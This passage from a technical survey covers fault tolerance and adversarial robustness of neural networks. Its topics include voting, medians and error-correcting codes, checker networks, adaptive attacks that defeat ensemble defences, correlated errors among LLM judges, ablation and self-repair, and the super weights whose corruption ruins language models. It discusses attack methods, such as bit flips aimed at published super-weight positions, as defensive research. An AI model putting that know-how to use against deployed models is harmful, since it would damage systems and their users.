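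Training with noise can make a network more robust even if it later runs on exact hardware. In the same study, the retrained network was harder to attack than the original in ordinary software, where no noise could hide its gradient. Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2025), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, also report a significant gain from training with simulated hardware defects. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) applies the idea to graphics processors by lowering the voltage only during training. The finished network runs at normal voltage, so an attacker who knows its weights can compute the gradient exactly, and a PGD test needs no averaging.

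## Tests of redundant copies, voting and ensembles

Running several copies of a network and comparing their answers works very well when faults affect one copy at a time, but much less well when a single cause, such as an adversarial input, affects them all. Building the copies differently helps somewhat, but separately built programs, image classifiers and language models still share many of their failures.

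### Majority voting and shared failures

Suppose that three copies of a network each fail with probability p, independently of one another. A majority vote fails if two or three copies fail:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.01, this is about 0.0003, so voting cuts the failure rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400. The formula slightly overestimates the failure rate for a classifier, because two copies that fail with different wrong answers leave no majority, and the system can then stop or run again.

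Now suppose that a tenth of each copy's failures have a cause that all the copies share, such as a disturbance in the power supply or an error in the file from which they all load their weights. The shared cause strikes with probability 0.001, and each copy otherwise fails by itself with probability 0.009:

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012

The failure rate is four times as high as before, and the shared cause accounts for 80% of it. Adding copies hardly helps, because five copies with this shared cause still fail at least once in 1,000 runs, whereas five fully independent copies would fail about once in 100,000.

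When identical copies receive the same adversarial input, the vote fails exactly as often as a single copy would, however many copies there are.

An attacker who flips bits in one copy's memory leaves the other copies intact, so the attack has to succeed on at least two of the three. But when p is greater than 0.5, voting makes the attacker more likely to succeed than if there were only one copy. If an attack on each copy succeeds with probability 0.8, the attacker damages at least two of the three with probability 0.896. CoarseHammer, the bit-flip attack that needs only a network's architecture, succeeded at least 80% of the time against each language model when the flips landed in the targeted parts.

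### Averages and medians

Majority voting doesn't suit networks that output a quantity, because two sound copies may give slightly different numbers. Suppose five copies compute a motor voltage as 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 and, after a flipped exponent bit, 10³⁰. The mean is 2 × 10²⁹, while the median, the middle value, is 5.0. Even if an attacker controls two of the five outputs, the median stays within the range of the three sound ones.

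Another reason El-Mhamdi and colleagues chose the median is that its probability of exceeding the error limit falls exponentially with the number of independent copies, R. The median exceeds the limit only if about half the copies do. They state that if each copy exceeds the limit with probability below 1/3, the median does so with probability below (1/3)^(R/2). Averaging the copies divides the variance by R, so the failure bound from Chebyshev's inequality shrinks only in proportion to 1/R.

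The median does improve exponentially, but more slowly than El-Mhamdi and colleagues' formula implies, because the formula gives the chance that one particular half of the copies fails, and there are many ways to choose a half. With three copies that each fail a third of the time, the voting formula gives a failure rate of 7/27, or 0.26, whereas theirs gives (1/3)^(3/2), or 0.19. With 20 such copies, the number they used in a test on MNIST, their formula gives less than one failure in 59,000, but the true rate can be several percent. Reaching that test's target of 1 failure in 100,000 would take roughly 150 such copies, though 20 are enough if each copy fails no more than one time in ten.

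A median cannot remove an error that all the copies share. If every copy's output is 0.3 volts too high, so is the median.

### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code protects stored bits without keeping whole copies of them. For example, a memory can store four data bits, a, b, c and d, along with three check bits that record whether a + b + d, a + c + d and b + c + d are odd. Flipping a makes the first and second checks fail, flipping b the first and third, flipping c the second and third, and flipping d all three. Flipping a check bit makes only its own check fail. The memory can therefore identify any single flipped bit from the pattern of failed checks and flip it back.

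This small code cannot correct two flips. If a and b both flip, the first check still holds and the other two fail, as they would if only c had flipped. The memory then flips c to correct it, which leaves three wrong bits instead of two.

Longer blocks need proportionally fewer check bits. A common code for server memory adds eight check bits to 64 data bits, or 12.5%, enough to correct any single flip and detect any two. Three flips in the same block can still produce the same check result as one. Random flips rarely do this, but an attacker who knows the code can try to cause it. Stronger codes, such as the one assumed in the tests of LEAN, correct a dozen flips per block but need many more check bits.

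An error-detecting code finds only changes to the stored bits. It does not catch arithmetic errors, and it cannot detect an adversarial input because such an input does not change the weights.

### Checking by a smaller network

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeepDyve*, considered the overhead of codes for memory and triple copies of the arithmetic units too high, so they run a much smaller network, the checker, beside the main one. If the two agree on the class, the system accepts the answer. If they disagree, the main network runs again and the system accepts its second answer whatever the checker's output, so a false alarm adds running time without reducing accuracy.

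The extra computing is what the checker itself uses plus the share of inputs that need a second run. For a nearly perfect main network, a checker 1% of its size with 80% accuracy adds 1% + 20% = 21%. A 5% checker with 92% accuracy adds 13%, and a 10% checker with 94% accuracy adds 16%, so the middle size adds the least. To reduce false alarms further, the team trained the checker to imitate the main network, including its mistakes. They also let it treat some easily confused classes as one, so it cannot detect a fault that turns one of these classes into another.

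The team tested DeepDyve on eight-bit networks, with random bit flips and with the gradient-ranked search for damaging flips. Coverage is the share of fault-induced misclassifications that the system detects. The last column shows the range check from the early fault-injection campaigns, which flags activations outside their normal range. These are the results when all misclassifications count equally:

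| Images | Extra computing | Coverage, random flips | Coverage, searched flips | Range check, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.1% | 75.9% | 97.9% | 9.1% |
| Traffic signs | 2.6% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.4% | 80.8% | 99.6% | 13.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36.8% | 83.0% | 99.98% | 12.7% |

The range check caught most harmful faults in its original tests but does poorly here, because a bit flip in an eight-bit weight seldom pushes an activation out of its normal range. DeepDyve's figures may not be accurate to the decimal places given, since another table in the paper gives coverage that differs by up to 6.5 points for the same settings.

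Li and colleagues summarise their results as a 90% reduction in risk for about 10% more computing. On CIFAR-100, they reached this only by counting errors on three quarters of the classes as harmless. The traffic-sign system did better than these figures without counting any errors as harmless. Its main network was over 98% accurate, so a small checker could agree with it on nearly every picture.

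The search for flips targeted only the main network, so it was not an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the checker could look for flips that cause errors only between merged classes. Li and colleagues argue that damaging both networks in a coordinated way is very difficult. They estimate that when random faults make both networks fail, the two wrong answers match 8.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.49% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

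A more serious weakness is that a flipped weight stays flipped in the second run, so the main network makes the same mistake again and the system accepts it. DeepDyve would detect most such failures but repair them only if it also reloaded the weights before the second run. Li and colleagues instead assume that a fault does not recur in the next run, since preparing a Rowhammer attack takes minutes.

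DeepDyve is not designed to handle adversarial inputs. If both networks assign an altered image the same wrong class, the system accepts it. If only the main network is wrong, the disagreement makes the system run that network again, which gives the same wrong class.

### Different versions that fail together

The checker differs from the main network, and engineers have long hoped that such differences would prevent common-cause failures. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this idea on ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, the individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

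Programs written separately can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that two programs each fail on 0.1% of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard and the failures are independent, both programs fail on one input in a million. But if all the failures occur on a hard 1% of inputs, and each program fails on a tenth of those, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all inputs, or one in 10,000. This is a hundred times as often, even though each program still fails on 0.1% of inputs overall and neither program's failure on a given hard input makes the other's more likely.

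Separately trained networks also find the same pictures hard. An attacker makes this worse by creating such pictures on purpose.

### Why adversarial inputs transfer

An adversarial input transfers if it was computed for one network and also fools another. This can happen even when the two networks have little in common, as the weighted sum from the first section shows. On a digit image of 784 pixels, an FGSM change of ε per pixel raises the sum by 784·ε·m, where m is the size of a weight.

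If the second network has weights of the same size as the first network's, but only 60% of their signs match, the changes computed for the first network push 60% of the second network's terms in the harmful direction and 40% in the other. The net effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the full effect, or 157 times ε·m. Random changes of the same size typically have an effect of 28 times ε·m. The transferred attack is therefore more than five times as strong as random noise, even though the signs agree only slightly more often than chance.

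Networks trained for the same task tend to agree in this way because the same patterns in the data help all of them tell the classes apart. Goodfellow and colleagues gave essentially this explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. A deep network is not a single weighted sum, so the calculation shows why partial similarity can be enough for an attack to transfer, but not how often that happens.

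An attacker who knows all the networks can use the gradient of their combined loss to find changes that harm several of them at once, without relying on transfer. Voting protects a picture only if no small change to it fools a majority of the networks.

### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. Their attacker knew every component. Against a group of classifiers, the attack minimised

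‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ J(F_j(x′), t)

The first part keeps the altered picture x′ close to the original x, measured by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Each J is a penalty that is high until network F_j chooses the attacker's class t, and c sets the balance between closeness and these penalties.

One defence, the specialists+1 ensemble, combined a network that recognised all ten MNIST digits with 20 specialists that each recognised only some of them. Its designers hoped that no single change to an image could fool all the networks at once. For every digit that He and colleagues attacked, they found a change that made the general network and every relevant specialist assign the same wrong class. The average distance between the original and altered images was 2.50, 81% more than was needed to fool an undefended network.

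The second defence, feature squeezing, runs one network on the original picture, on a copy with fewer brightness levels and on a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. On MNIST, the attack had to change pictures by an average distance of 1.38 without any defence, 3.86 against the reduced brightness levels alone and 4.76 against the combination. The combination therefore increased the required distance by 23% over reduced brightness levels, the stronger of the two methods.

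On CIFAR-10, the distance was 0.945 against reduced brightness levels alone and 0.601 against the combination. A picture that gets past the combined check should normally also fool the network after the reduction, so the attack on the single method probably didn't find the smallest possible change. Better attacks could lower any of these distances.

For the third test, the team combined three detectors designed separately by different researchers. The system rejected a picture if any of them flagged it. On CIFAR-10, this raised the distance needed to fool the system by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so a distance of 0.18 typically changes each one by about 0.003, which is less than one of the 256 brightness levels in which computers usually store pictures.

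Transfer between detectors explains part of this weak result. Pictures made to evade either of the first two detectors also evaded the third 92% and 96% of the time, so the third added little. Transfer rates between the first two were lower, at 43% and 51%. Pictures made to evade the third detector evaded the others only 18% and 21% of the time. An attacker could therefore gain a lot by starting from the right detector.

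Each of these experiments started from only 100 pictures, and the defences are old. But the comparison still applies to later proposals, because each design had looked much stronger against attackers who ignored it. Feature squeezing, for example, had correctly sorted 99.74% of ordinary and altered pictures in its designers' tests with simpler attacks.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed an ensemble that needs only one network. The network receives several versions of each picture at once, at different resolutions and with random noise and shifts. Small classifiers attached to intermediate layers each score the classes, and the system combines their scores. They proposed this because they had observed that when an attack makes the whole network classify a dog as a car, the features in the intermediate layers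 often still indicate a dog.

Simple averaging would let an attacker concentrate on one member and make its wrong score so high that it outweighs the others. The combination rule, CrossMax, prevents this in three steps:

1. Subtract each member's highest score from all its scores, so that no member can dominate by using larger numbers.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it, so that one enthusiastic member cannot carry a class.
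3. For each class, take the median of the members' scores, or a fixed rank such as the third highest when the members are layers of one network.

Without adversarial training, the defence kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was comparable to that of the three best defences on a public ranking, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was five points higher than that of the best specialised method.

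Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and built a stronger attack step by step:

| Attack, each row adding to the PGD attack above it | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, for comparison | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
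| Computed on a copy that averages the layers' scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over several noisy runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The figures fell to 10.9% and 13.6% when a picture was counted as fooling the system if either this attack or a second one succeeded. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack. The resulting pictures also fooled the real system, so CrossMax had largely hidden the gradient rather than removed the weakness. Averaging the gradients dealt with the random noise, as in the test that most studies of noisy hardware left out.

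The first version of the re-evaluation had its own error. It reported accuracy close to zero, but the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the limit on changes in each round from the previous round's picture instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. Fort (2025) documented the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and Zhang and colleagues corrected it. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

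Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited adaptive attack. The model tested was a stronger one that combined all 54 layers, so this result does not contradict the 13.6%. The note describes the attack only briefly, and a more thorough attack might lower the accuracy.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks are not really failures of the defence, because a network is not wrong to react to a change that alters what people see. At a lecture, the audience saw altered pictures of a house and the sea, and mostly made the same mistakes as the network, choosing road for the house and mountain for the sea. With only two selected pictures and a short list of possible answers, this demonstration cannot show how often attacks change what people see.

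### The advantage that ensembles keep

Ensembles can retain some advantage when the attacker knows about them. The combinations that He and colleagues attacked took larger changes to fool than an undefended network did. Ensemble Everything Everywhere kept 11% and 14% accuracy under a strong attack with a limit of 8/255, with a sampling error of about three points because only 100 pictures were tested. This is a real gain, since an ordinary network has almost no accuracy left under such an attack. It is still small compared with the gain from adversarial training, which already kept 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017 under attacks of the same size.

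Error-correcting codes offer another way to build an ensemble. Each class gets a string of bits, and each network predicts one bit. The system picks the class whose string is closest to the predicted bits. If every pair of classes differs in at least five bits, two networks can be wrong without changing the answer. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, found that such ensembles resist adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles of convolutional networks, and that adversarial training designed for them helps further. The members learn different tasks, so an attack on one is less likely to work on the others. The code still doesn't guarantee robustness, because a single altered picture can cause many members to err at once.

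Ordinary ensembles also restrict the attacker somewhat. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes a search for one change that fools a network on many of 128 pictures at once. When the attack had to fool the average of up to ten separately trained CIFAR-10 networks, it succeeded on fewer pictures as the ensemble grew. This does not show that any particular picture was safe, because fooling a network on many pictures with the same change is much harder than fooling it on one.

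Other results are less favourable. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reported that an ensemble whose members see differently transformed pictures did not provide the expected protection against adaptive attacks. *CARE* (2024) reviewed the conflicting literature and concluded that it was still unclear whether ensembles make a system more robust.

### Shared errors among language models

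Users of language models often ask several models the same question and take the majority answer, or have several models judge a piece of work. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that the models' errors are not independent, even though the models come from different companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. On one test, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong and chose at random would agree a third of the time. When both were wrong, the tested models agreed substantially more often than that. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel therefore also tends to select models that make the same errors.

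The effect of correlation on a vote is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let N models each be right with probability p, and let ρ be the average correlation between any two models' results, where 0 means none and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. According to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the variance of the share of models that are right is

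p(1 − p)/N · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Independent models would have a variance of p(1 − p)/N. By this measure, N correlated models are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ however many models are added. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for the vote itself. If all pairs of models are equally correlated, the error rate approaches a fixed value, which is not necessarily zero, as models are added.

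Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. This correlation implies that the ten judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that adding more judges could not raise that number above 4.8. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

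*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a stronger effect, in which nine judges amounted to only two effective votes. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their reliability from the pattern of their answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when the weights came from the correct answers.

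Voting can do worse than picking one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. If 15 independent models were each right 80% of the time, a majority of them would be right 99.6% of the time, but these models often made the same mistakes. Those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

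At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the study takes as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because on questions with four options, 15 independent random guessers would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

Error correlations from different studies are hard to compare. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, part of this correlation arises because the models forecast the same events. Two forecasters who gave every event a probability of 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would make the same error on each event. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is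 fair only if that research measured errors in the same way on similarly unpredictable events.

Measures of diversity have a similar problem. Accurate models often agree because they are right, so a measure based on agreement can partly reflect ability. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tries to separate diversity from ability. The important cases for voting are when two models give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often this happens directly, by combining how often both models are wrong with how often they then choose the same option.

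All these measurements use ordinary questions, for which an average correlation is a sensible summary. An attacker would instead look for inputs on which the models fail together, and a low average correlation does not make such inputs hard to find. Fort and Lakshminarayanan show that attacks can transfer between systems. They altered pictures using changes built from several resolutions, and the pictures also fooled large vision-language models for which the changes had not been computed.

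## Removing parts of large language models

A single language model can also have redundancy if some parts make up for the loss of others. Researchers look for it by ablation, which means removing a part to see what changes. Setting a part's output to zero has the same effect as a crash fault, except that the experimenter chooses the part. Researchers use most ablation studies to find out what each part does, so the results show only indirectly how much damage a model can tolerate.

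An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. A layer contains a set of these heads and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each head and feed-forward block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the final total determines a score for each possible next token.

### How later parts compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole layers from a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. To remove an attention layer, they replaced its output with outputs from 15 other prompts in turn. They compared the layer's direct contribution to the top token's score with how much that score fell when they removed the layer.

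If a layer adds 2.0 to the top token's score and nothing else changes, removing it should lower the score by 2.0. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, later parts restored about 70% of the loss, which would shrink the drop to 0.6. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top token's score but lowered it less after the removal.

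The study also reports that the contribution removed at layer 23 explained 92% of the variation in the later layers' response, which is not the same as the share restored. Early layers added almost nothing directly to the score, but removing one did a lot of damage because later layers depended on its output.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several models and tested the models on general text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head's contribution falls by 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

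Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head. The neurons responsible also varied. When one head was removed from a small Pythia model, no neuron ranked among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

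Some of the measured repair does not protect the model's answer. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number that reflects its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and every score grows. If r is the old divisor over the new one, s the original score and d the change in the head's contribution, the score changes by

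(r − 1)·s + r·d

Rescaling multiplies all the scores by the same number, so it can't change which is highest, even when it seems to repair much of the loss in one score. With s = 15, d = −0.5 and r = 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so more than half of the loss seems repaired. But if a rival token scores 14 and the head did not affect it, the margin falls from 1.0 to 0.5 without the rescaling and to 0.51 with it. Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% to this effect, but they describe that figure as a share of the head's contribution in one place and as a share of the repair in another.

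### Backups and counterweights

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, an early language model. When a sentence says that Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, three attention heads help the model answer "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

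Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring how much each head's importance grows after the main heads are removed. Their method ranks a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that examines only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method no longer found these backups. The compensation therefore depends on which heads are removed as well as on how much damage the removal does.

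Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such parts switch on when something fails. They changed the signal from one or two important neurons while four models judged statements true or false. A dose λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is halfway between the neuron's values for a true statement and a matching false one, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. They found that another part's contribution to the right answer roughly followed a straight line:

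E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −0.7. The part contributes −0.2 at the normal dose, so it slightly opposes the right answer. At λ = 0 it contributes +0.5. The part has responded to the signal in the same way throughout, although it looks like a backup that has switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight.

The team tested 81 parts, of which 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. However, the team had selected parts whose weights were linked to words for truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The response also levelled off beyond λ = −1, so there is no reason to expect counterweights to cancel the enormous values that some bit flips produce.

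Similar opposition occurs between whole layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added, even when no part of the model has been removed. Removing a layer's output would also remove the need for that correction. This can't explain every case of self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show this pattern.

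A component that counteracts a signal is less useful for fault tolerance than a backup component. The counteracting component softens the loss of the signal, but it also reduces the intact model's margin.

### Single values that the model needs

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Llama-7B to zero, and the model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.11% to 35.14%. They call this weight a super weight. Setting 7,000 other large weights to zero lowered accuracy only to 69.22%.

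The damage is clearer in perplexity, which rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. Given a prompt that calls summer hot and then begins a sentence about winter, the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next token was "the", at 9.0%.

The super weight is in a feed-forward block near the start of the model. It multiplies a value that is already large, producing an enormous activation that the residual stream carries through the later layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues had studied such activations in other models in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median activation was 0.2. For a short text, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a layer's output were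 massive activations.

These activations are nearly the same for any input, so they act like a built-in constant. They occur at the first token and, in some models, at punctuation marks or other words with little meaning. Attention heads in later layers direct most of their attention to these tokens, which adds a nearly fixed amount to the heads' outputs.

The table shows what happened when researchers set a few values to zero. The accuracy tests differ between studies.

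| Model | Set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (Yu and colleagues) | 1 weight | 5.67 → 1,211 | 70.1% → 35.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B (Sun and colleagues) | Up to 4 activations | 5.47 → infinite | 69.0% → 36.8% |
| LLaMA2-13B (Sun and colleagues) | 2 activations | 4.88 → 5,729 | 71.9% → 37.5% |

Restoring the massive activation repaired only part of the damage caused by removing the super weight. Yu and colleagues report that it recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, but two of the seven restored scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, while the other five remain far lower. The two matching scores may be copying errors. Recovery on the other five tests is about 31%.

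*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models, using known super-weight positions. In OLMo-7B, removing only two of the four super weights listed by Yu and colleagues raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice science test only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss much of the damage to a model's ability to write.

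Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights in five other models and saw no effect. They conclude that not all models have super weights, but their test cannot show this because they chose weights by size. Yu and colleagues had located super weights by looking for spikes in activations, and had already found that removing thousands of other large weights did little harm.

Both 2026 studies of counterweights and super weights used models from 2024 or earlier. There is less evidence about newer models, but *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations in Google's Gemma 3, a 2025 model, can exceed about 65,500, the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can store. They then become infinite and make the calculations unstable without any hardware fault. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes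 concentration at the level of whole sub-networks, or experts. In models that send each token through only a few of many experts, a very small number of experts play a pivotal role.

Protecting the super weights alone may not be enough. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single value entering one feed-forward block controls whether massive activations appear. A fault that changes this value could therefore do similar damage even if every weight is intact. A range check meant to prevent such damage could also cause it. For example, limiting LLaMA2-7B's activations to 100 would remove most of the constant that the later layers need.

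### Both in the same model

Llama-7B has both self-repair and a super weight. Rushing and Nanda removed a head near the end of the model and found that, in over 40% of the cases they examined, a single later neuron made up for at least 10% of its contribution. A late head adds one contribution among many, and other parts can add more or subtract less when it is missing. The super weight is near the start and helps to produce a constant that the later layers use on every input, so losing it is a common-cause failure that also affects the parts that might compensate for a missing head.

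Compensation can mislead a tester who removes one part at a time. The three heads in GPT-2 seem unimportant because their backups compensate, and the backups seem unimportant because the three heads are still there. Someone who pruned the model based on these results could remove both groups and do far more damage than they expected from the separate tests. Measuring the remaining heads again after each removal, as Segee did with weights, would expose the backups.

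An average can also hide a single critical weight. Suppose a tester removes 7,001 weights from Llama-7B one at a time, and removing the super weight lowers accuracy by 35 points while removing any of the others does no harm. The average loss is 35/7,001, or 0.005 points. A random sample of that size from all 7 billion weights would almost certainly miss the super weight, just as random fault-injection campaigns miss a few fatal bits.

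An attacker could target super weights rather than pick weights at random. Yu and colleagues found super weights by running a model on a single prompt, and they published the positions for several public models. The positions were the same in the two instruction-tuned versions they checked, so a developer who adapts a public model may inherit a known target.

Bit flips that only shrank a weight did no serious harm to the image classifiers, but they are dangerous when they hit a super weight, because losing its contribution is enough to ruin a language model. In float16, clearing the second-highest exponent bit of a super weight of 0.8 divides it by 256, which should be almost as harmful as setting it to zero.

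### Zero, the mean or another input's value

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the removed value. Suppose a neuron's output averages 10 and is 11 on the current input. Replacing that output with zero changes it by 11, replacing it with its mean changes it by 1, and replacing it with its value on another input, such as 9, changes it by 2.

The effect of removing massive activations depends on what replaces them. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, perplexity became infinite. Setting them to their mean instead left perplexity at 5.47 and changed accuracy by only 0.01 points. The model's performance therefore depends on these values, but hardly on their small variations from one text to another. A tester who used only the mean would miss the failure caused by zeroing.

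Zero can also produce a misleading result because it is not always a neutral value. Suppose a neuron sends 6 for true statements and 2 for false ones, with 4 as the neutral midpoint. The dose that corresponds to a replacement value v is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the value for the opposite statement minus the normal value. For a true statement, Δ is −4, so zero gives λ = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles it. For a false statement, Δ is 4 and λ is +2, so zero strengthens the correct signal instead of removing it. Replacing the output with 4 removes the signal in both cases.

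Replacing a neuron's value with its value from another input keeps it within its normal range, but the result depends on which input is used. A value from another true statement would leave the signal at 6, while one from a false statement would reverse it. McGrath and colleagues found large differences between replacements and averaged over several to reduce the noise. Averaging is reasonable for studying what a layer normally does, but an adversary who could choose the replacement would use the most damaging one.

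Rushing and Nanda recommend against replacing outputs with zero in studies of how models work, because it can create internal states that no input would produce. In their tests, it also changed the normalisation more than the other replacements. But a crashed part outputs zero, so a test of fault tolerance has to include this case. The 70% recovery in the Chinchilla model was measured after replacing outputs with those from other prompts, so it does not show that the model would recover as well if a layer crashed.

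## Records of hardware faults in deployed systems

Researchers deliberately caused most of the faults described so far, but companies that run large data centres have also recorded faults that arose on their own. The hardest to catch cause silent data corruption, a wrong result that no hardware check reports. Error-correcting codes protect much of a server's memory but few of its arithmetic circuits, so a processor can compute 2 × 3 as 5 and log nothing unusual.

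### The first accounts from large operators

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta. A program calculated the size of each compressed file and skipped any file of size zero. Some non-empty files went missing from the database. Engineers logged every step on every machine involved and traced the losses to one machine, whose logs showed no sign of trouble.

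Engineers at Meta investigated a program that produced intermittent errors. When they made it run as a single sequence of instructions, the errors recurred every time on one core (one of the processor's separate computing units). This core gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, but correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵². The engineers cut the code needed to reproduce the fault from 430,000 lines to 60. Tests on hundreds of thousands of Meta's machines found hundreds of processors with silent errors, or very roughly one in a thousand.

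*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported similar faults at Google and called the affected cores "mercurial". *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a commentary that quotes both papers at length, gives Google's rate as a few such cores per several thousand machines. Google withheld the exact figure for business reasons. Its engineers noticed the problem after a harmless change to a software library made servers use some rare instructions more often. One core made matching errors when encrypting and decrypting data, so a check on that core would have found nothing wrong, but decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish.

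In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) still put the rate at about one device in a thousand. They tested over 3,000 servers that Google suspected or knew to be defective, and detected errors on 100 of them. Their method runs individual instructions twice within a program and compares the results. Data centres more often compare a program's final output with a known correct answer. In the same test programs, checking only final outputs would have missed 42 of the 100 servers. The checks failed to detect errors on 31, and the other 11 showed errors only in programs that have no final output to check.

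### Interruptions and replays in AI training

Training a large model spreads one calculation over thousands of chips for weeks. If one chip in a thousand is defective, a run on 16,000 chips will include about 16 defective ones unless the operator finds them first.

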